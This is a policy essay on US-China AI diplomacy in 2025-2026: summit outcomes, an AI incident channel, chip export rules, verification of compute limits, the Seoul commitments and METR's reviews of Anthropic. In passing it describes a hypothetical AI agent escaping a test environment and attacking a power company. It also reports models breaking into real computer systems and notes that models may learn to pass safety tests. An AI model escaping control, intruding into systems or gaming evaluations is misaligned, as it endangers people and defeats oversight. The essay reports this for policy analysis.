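Trump began his second term with a trade war against China, which made AI diplomacy less likely. But the dispute also showed that each country could hurt the other. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi reached a deal in South Korea in late 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to lift those controls and stop retaliating against American chip companies. The two governments could evidently bargain over technology restrictions when both had something to withdraw.

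The leaders then met three times in 2026, with a fourth meeting due in mid-December.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Outcome relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Beijing | New channels for consultation; plans for a Board of Trade |
| 23–25 September | Washington | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 19 November | Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent |
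| Mid-December | Miami, at the G20 summit | Still to come |

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presented the Beijing meeting as a step towards a more practical discussion of AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argued that Xi wanted to gain time and head off new American tariffs and export controls. Both accounts can be right, because a country that needs a pause in the trade war has good reason to offer practical cooperation on something else.

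Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held a first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Including AI in the trade talks gave the subject regular meetings with senior officials, but it also meant that a dispute over tariffs could interrupt discussions of AI safety.

### The incident channel

At the Washington summit the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. Their statements were nearly identical in substance, but the American one, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two militaries were also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but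 cites analysts who thought regular contact between officials could stop problems from escalating.

The channel resembles the 1963 hotline. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and started breaking into computers at a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government and order a response. A prompt warning that named the developer and explained how to block the agent could prevent that. Both countries would benefit from such a warning even if they kept competing.

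The channel's value depends on details that were still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, says the November talks needed to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how soon to report them, what to share, and what the consequences would be for failing to report. Consequences are the hardest to settle, because a government that reports an escaped system may reveal a weakness or expose a company to lawsuits.

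Bessent expected the dialogue to go further, and said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. Two weeks later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due in November. In it, Gilad Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on those requirements would be a shared limit, unlike an exchange of good practice.

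### New chip rules on the day of the Shenzhen meeting

American chip policy changed direction several times after 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It later allowed licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip that exceeded the 2022 and 2023 performance limits on exports there.

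The next move tightened controls on American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries instead of buying. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of a standard performance measure, across one data centre or several linked ones. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model.

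The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department was preparing an AI safety dialogue with China and a new restriction on China's AI companies at the same time. This fits the American position that the two are separate, but it also gives China another example of the contradiction it complains about.

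The controls may also be becoming somewhat less useful in bargaining. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls still slow China down. But the more China relies on its own chips, the less the United States can offer by relaxing the controls.

### Agreement in Shenzhen and disagreement over global rules

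EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Yet the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

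This is potentially much wider than the Lima statement, since it covers all military decisions and not only those about nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer. An invasion is clearly a major action, but a single drone strike or automated cyberattack may not be. A human could be "involved" by approving a whole operation in advance and leaving every later choice to software. Automatic defences such as the Phalanx gun would presumably still be allowed as minor actions.

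Tanner and colleagues had already seen a widening divide between the two countries over global rules at the summits of mid-2026. In June American officials promoted "innovation sovereignty", and in July China founded its World AI Cooperation Organization. Each country was recruiting partners for its own version of AI governance. This competition for partners helps explain why Washington can accept a private channel with Beijing but not a global framework. A bilateral deal does not give China a leading role in writing rules for everyone else.

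Just Security, an American journal on law and security, found in 2025 that the two governments' AI plans were becoming more alike in three areas, although China framed its own in opposition to export controls. This similarity does not make shared limits more likely if both governments plan to advance quickly.

### Which events support each view

The chip controls are the clearest evidence that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. Two American presidents from opposing parties tightened them within days of a meeting with Xi, at a cost to American chip companies. China has also made a sacrifice by developing its own chips when it could have bought better ones. Sacrifices like these are better evidence of what states believe than speeches are.

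The nuclear statement and the incident channel support the idea that shared danger can change how the two governments weigh an agreement. The nuclear commitment also seems to have outlasted a change of president, since Bessent's account of Shenzhen extends the principle. But neither measure required either country to slow AI development. Two states in a prisoner's dilemma over frontier models would still want to avoid an accidental war, so these agreements do not show that either government sees the wider race as a stag hunt.

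The two countries' incentives seem to differ across uses of AI. In nuclear launch decisions and accidents, neither gains by acting recklessly alone, and they have made progress. In training and selling frontier models, the United States, at least, behaves as if winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Chatham House says that the United States sees no reason to limit its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. It concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present.

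That conclusion could change if either government came to believe that it might lose control of its own systems. A government's response to required tests before release, the subject Abiri proposed, would be a useful indication of whether it believed this. The tests would slow developers down and cost them money, so a government that expected to win safely would resist them, while one that feared an accident would have a reason to accept them even before it fully trusted the other side.

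## Whether compliance can be checked

A government that wanted to limit frontier AI would still hesitate if it could not tell whether its rivals were following the same limits. Verification, the methods that parties to an agreement use to check on each other, can make up for some of the missing trust. In the stag hunt, early warning of cheating would lower the confidence a cautious state needs below two-thirds. The amount of warning a state can expect depends on what the agreement limits.

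### Training runs, capabilities, safeguards and military software

Missiles are easy to inspect because they are large, few and hard to mistake for anything else. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could count the warheads on missiles and the nuclear weapons on bombers.

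The nearest equivalent in AI is a large training run, which takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and weeks or months of work. But inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can find out what its chips are doing, because the same centre can train a forbidden model one month and run a bank's software the next, and look the same from outside.

A model's capabilities are much harder to check. Engineers can estimate a missile's range from its size and fuel, but tests can't reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as Bengio and colleagues warned in *Science*. MIRI also considers frontier models difficult to evaluate, but thinks evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed progress.

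Safeguards are easier to test in one respect, because anyone with access to a public chatbot can try to get it to help with a nerve agent. But the developer could run an unfiltered copy on its own computers. Inspectors therefore need to know that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this among the claims that new verification tools should be able to confirm.

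Military software is probably the hardest to check. If inspectors confirmed that all 200 drones at a base wait for a human order before attacking, a software update that night could remove this step without changing anything the inspectors had counted. Armies also have good reason to keep the code secret, since a rival who knew how a drone recognises its targets could learn to deceive it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how their understanding of November 2026 will work.

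### Compute thresholds

The total number of operations is also a convenient measure of a training run. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and its developer has extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

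Neither threshold marks a known level of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI based on an internationally approved safety case. The paper uses compute as a substitute because researchers don't yet know enough about AI safety to say what such a case should contain.

The arithmetic is simple enough for a company to do before it starts training. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so in practice the company gets 40% of that speed:

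- The whole cluster performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The same chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful models of 2024 were trained with roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's threshold then applied only to models at or near the frontier.

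Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Bengio and colleagues estimated, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would after two years take 10²⁵ ÷ 2.5², or 1.6 × 10²⁴, which is well below the threshold. The 10,000 chips could train it in less than five days, or 1,600 chips could do it in 29. Regulators can lower the threshold, but they will then have to monitor more harmless models and smaller data centres, which are easier to hide.

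Another gap is that limits on training computation don't cover the computation a model performs when it is used. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (one of its learned numbers) for each word or part of a word it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 words. If its owner lets it reason through a hard problem for a million words, it uses a thousand times as many and may reach a much better answer. An agreement that also limited this computation would require continuous monitoring of data centres, because the computation continues for as long as models are in use.

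### What each method would detect

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues examined ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or an undeclared data centre. A state can use some of them alone, while others need the suspected country's permission or changes to the chips. The table takes the uses and weaknesses from their survey but combines customs and financial records. The last column adds what a rival would learn from each method.

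| Method | What it could detect | How it can fail | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings and the heat from chips | Underground sites; heat pumped into a lake or the sea | Location and approximate size |
| Power monitoring | Electricity use that suggests many chips | A data centre inside a power station | Size and how hard the site is working |
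| Customs and financial records | Unusual purchases of chips | Home-made or older chips; shell companies | Suppliers and spending |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites or training runs | Small, secretive teams; fear of reprisals | Anything the employee knows |
| Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips, excess capacity, suspicious activity logs | Hidden chips; falsified logs | Layout, security and perhaps customers' work |
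| Chip-factory inspections | Number and type of chips made | Hidden production lines | Manufacturing secrets |
| AI developer inspections | Unapproved code; missing safety tests | Hidden code; work moved to an unregistered organisation | Research methods |
| Chip location tracking | Chips that leave declared sites | Altered chips; false locations | Where a country keeps its computing power |
| Reports from devices on chips | Forbidden uses, or too many chips linked together | Altered software; training split between sites | Some details of the work |

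One method of checking is rarely enough. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 advanced chips might draw about 14 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 homes. But a large steelworks can use several times as much, so power monitoring alone might not distinguish a cluster capable of a 10²⁵-operation training run from an ordinary industrial site. In that case, customs records might show that the chips had entered the country but never reached a declared data centre.

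A chip registry makes such gaps easier to find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a registry to which states would report the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. States would be allowed to keep these chips only in certain places, such as factories, data centres and storage sites.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a country has registered 200,000 chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 5%. If inspectors choose 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the probability that all 60 are in place is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This method cannot detect the removal of chips that the country never registered, so inspectors would also want to see the factories.

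Devices on chips could report violations without a visit. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent Nvidia graphics cards that recognised and slowed the mining of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. But in 2021 Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one of its cards, and a government determined to cheat would have far more resources than a cryptocurrency miner. Millions of chips already in use also lack any such device.

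Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology. American financial regulators pay them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed the investment bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds shared $83 million. An engineer in a secret government laboratory would face much greater danger than a banker, and the government could stop the engineer from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews with staff, which would let each employee speak without having to seek out an inspector.

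The inspection methods that reveal the most about a training run also tend to expose the most secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would therefore allow sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. If inspectors still could not rule out forbidden work, the country would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would protect secrets, but few governments would agree to switch off military or hospital computers just because inspectors lacked a suitable tool.

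### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed assessments of how ready verification methods are. It draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and covers rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Verifiers would have to confirm that developers had described their declared work accurately and that nobody was doing undeclared work elsewhere.

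One of their approaches resembles a financial audit. The developer declares all the work its data centre has done. Auditors repeat parts of a declared training run on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They also use power meters to estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the meters indicate 10²⁵ operations in a month but the declared work adds up to 6 × 10²⁴, the developer must explain the other 4 × 10²⁴.

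Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own:

- **Security features built into chips** would give the clearest view of their work, but they pose unsolved technical problems and might require the replacement of existing chips.
- **Network taps**, which copy the data passing between chips, could in some versions work with existing hardware. The strongest versions would need new equipment.
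- **Power meters and other sensors**, combined with repeated calculations, could also work with existing chips. Engineers still have to develop tests that catch data designed to deceive the auditors.
- **Whistleblower programmes** are ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.
- **Interviews with staff** need little preparation but depend on whether people can lie without detection.
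- **National intelligence** is already available, but it is more adversarial and other countries find it hard to confirm.

So the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance soon. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical layers until these had undergone substantial research, trials and attempts to break them. They thought each problem they identified had a plausible solution, which is encouraging but far from a working system. They also warned that confirming compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule reduces the danger.

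Sixteen months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, described methods of varying maturity that still needed more research and testing. It discussed ways to turn general aims into claims that outsiders can check through oversight, technical proof or infrastructure.

Cryptography may help with technical proof. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. For example, a developer could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the model they tested, which would no longer match if the developer later changed the weights. The fingerprint would not show whether the tested model was safe.

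### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. The commitments included no inspections or penalties, but anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. About ten of the original sixteen companies met the deadline, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That count includes xAI, which published only a draft and then missed its own deadline for the final version.

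SaferAI, a French non-profit, later graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can be catastrophic. The frameworks scored only 8% to 35%. Companies generally had not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. These omissions made it very hard for anyone to check the most important promise made in Seoul, which was to stop in extreme cases.

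Anthropic has since changed its own version of that promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of the company's framework abandoned commitments to unilaterally slow down or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively from the frontier, which is a reason not to stop while others continue.

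The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why, so Anthropic did not clearly break its commitment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such updates may reflect better evidence, but they make it hard to hold a company to a limit over time.

Legislators have since made part of the promise compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and the EU's rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Even when a company publishes its framework, it is still the main source of evidence about itself. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

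### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Outside evaluators have had more access to Anthropic than to most developers, so their work there is a useful test of what such oversight can establish. METR is an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models and the risks they pose. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended.

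Their best guess in October 2026 was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

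An outsider with access can therefore reach a different view from the public's, even when the overall verdict is the same. But the review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, though it did neither.

METR gained much wider access that autumn, when six of its staff received almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Under the new terms, Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

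Giving evaluators more access brought more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore could not fully check the evaluators' reasoning, and the evaluators themselves were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

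A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepts that the risk of catastrophe in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The evaluators could not determine whether they had, even with extensive private data.

Outside scrutiny can also uncover facts that a company has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. While gathering records that METR had requested, Anthropic found a fourth case in records the search had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

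Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR's record partly answers the charge that it is too close. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR has no power to demand access that Anthropic refuses.

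A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on the tests may simply have learned to pass them. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran a test before anyone knows how much the result means. For now, inspectors could therefore check a rule that requires specific tests and security measures much more reliably than a rule that a model must be "safe".

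The conflict over secrecy would be worse with international inspectors. Anthropic withheld evidence from the public partly to keep it from competitors. A Chinese inspector at an American company would represent a competitor's government, and an American inspector in China would raise the same concern.

### Who could punish a major power?

Detecting a violation helps only if it leads to a penalty, and penalties for companies already exist. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion in Europe, enough to influence its decisions, but could treat California's fine as a minor expense.

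States are much harder to punish. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto sanctions against themselves. Sanctions may fail even against a weaker country. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Years of sanctions have not made it disarm.

The history of arms control between major powers is not reassuring either. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that a 1987 treaty prohibited. Russia denied this, and no international body could force it to give up the missile. Russia still had the missile in 2019, when the United States ended the treaty by withdrawing.

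Economic pressure is the most plausible alternative. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual deal. The same threat could later deter China from breaking the deal. But China can retaliate, as it showed by restricting rare earth exports in 2025, so carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States.

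Nobody has comparable power over the United States. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Either could in theory cut off supplies to American companies, but both depend on American military support. China could restrict its exports again. The EU could close its market to models from a country that broke the rules, but Europeans would lose access to some of the best systems.

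This leaves each major power with only one penalty it can impose without anyone else's consent: abandoning the agreement and resuming the race. That threat deters cheating only if the other side learns of a violation while it can still catch up. With 10,000 chips, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 29 days, so inspectors who visited every three months might arrive after the forbidden model was finished. Even if the government then agreed to delete the model, the inspectors would need proof that no copies remained.
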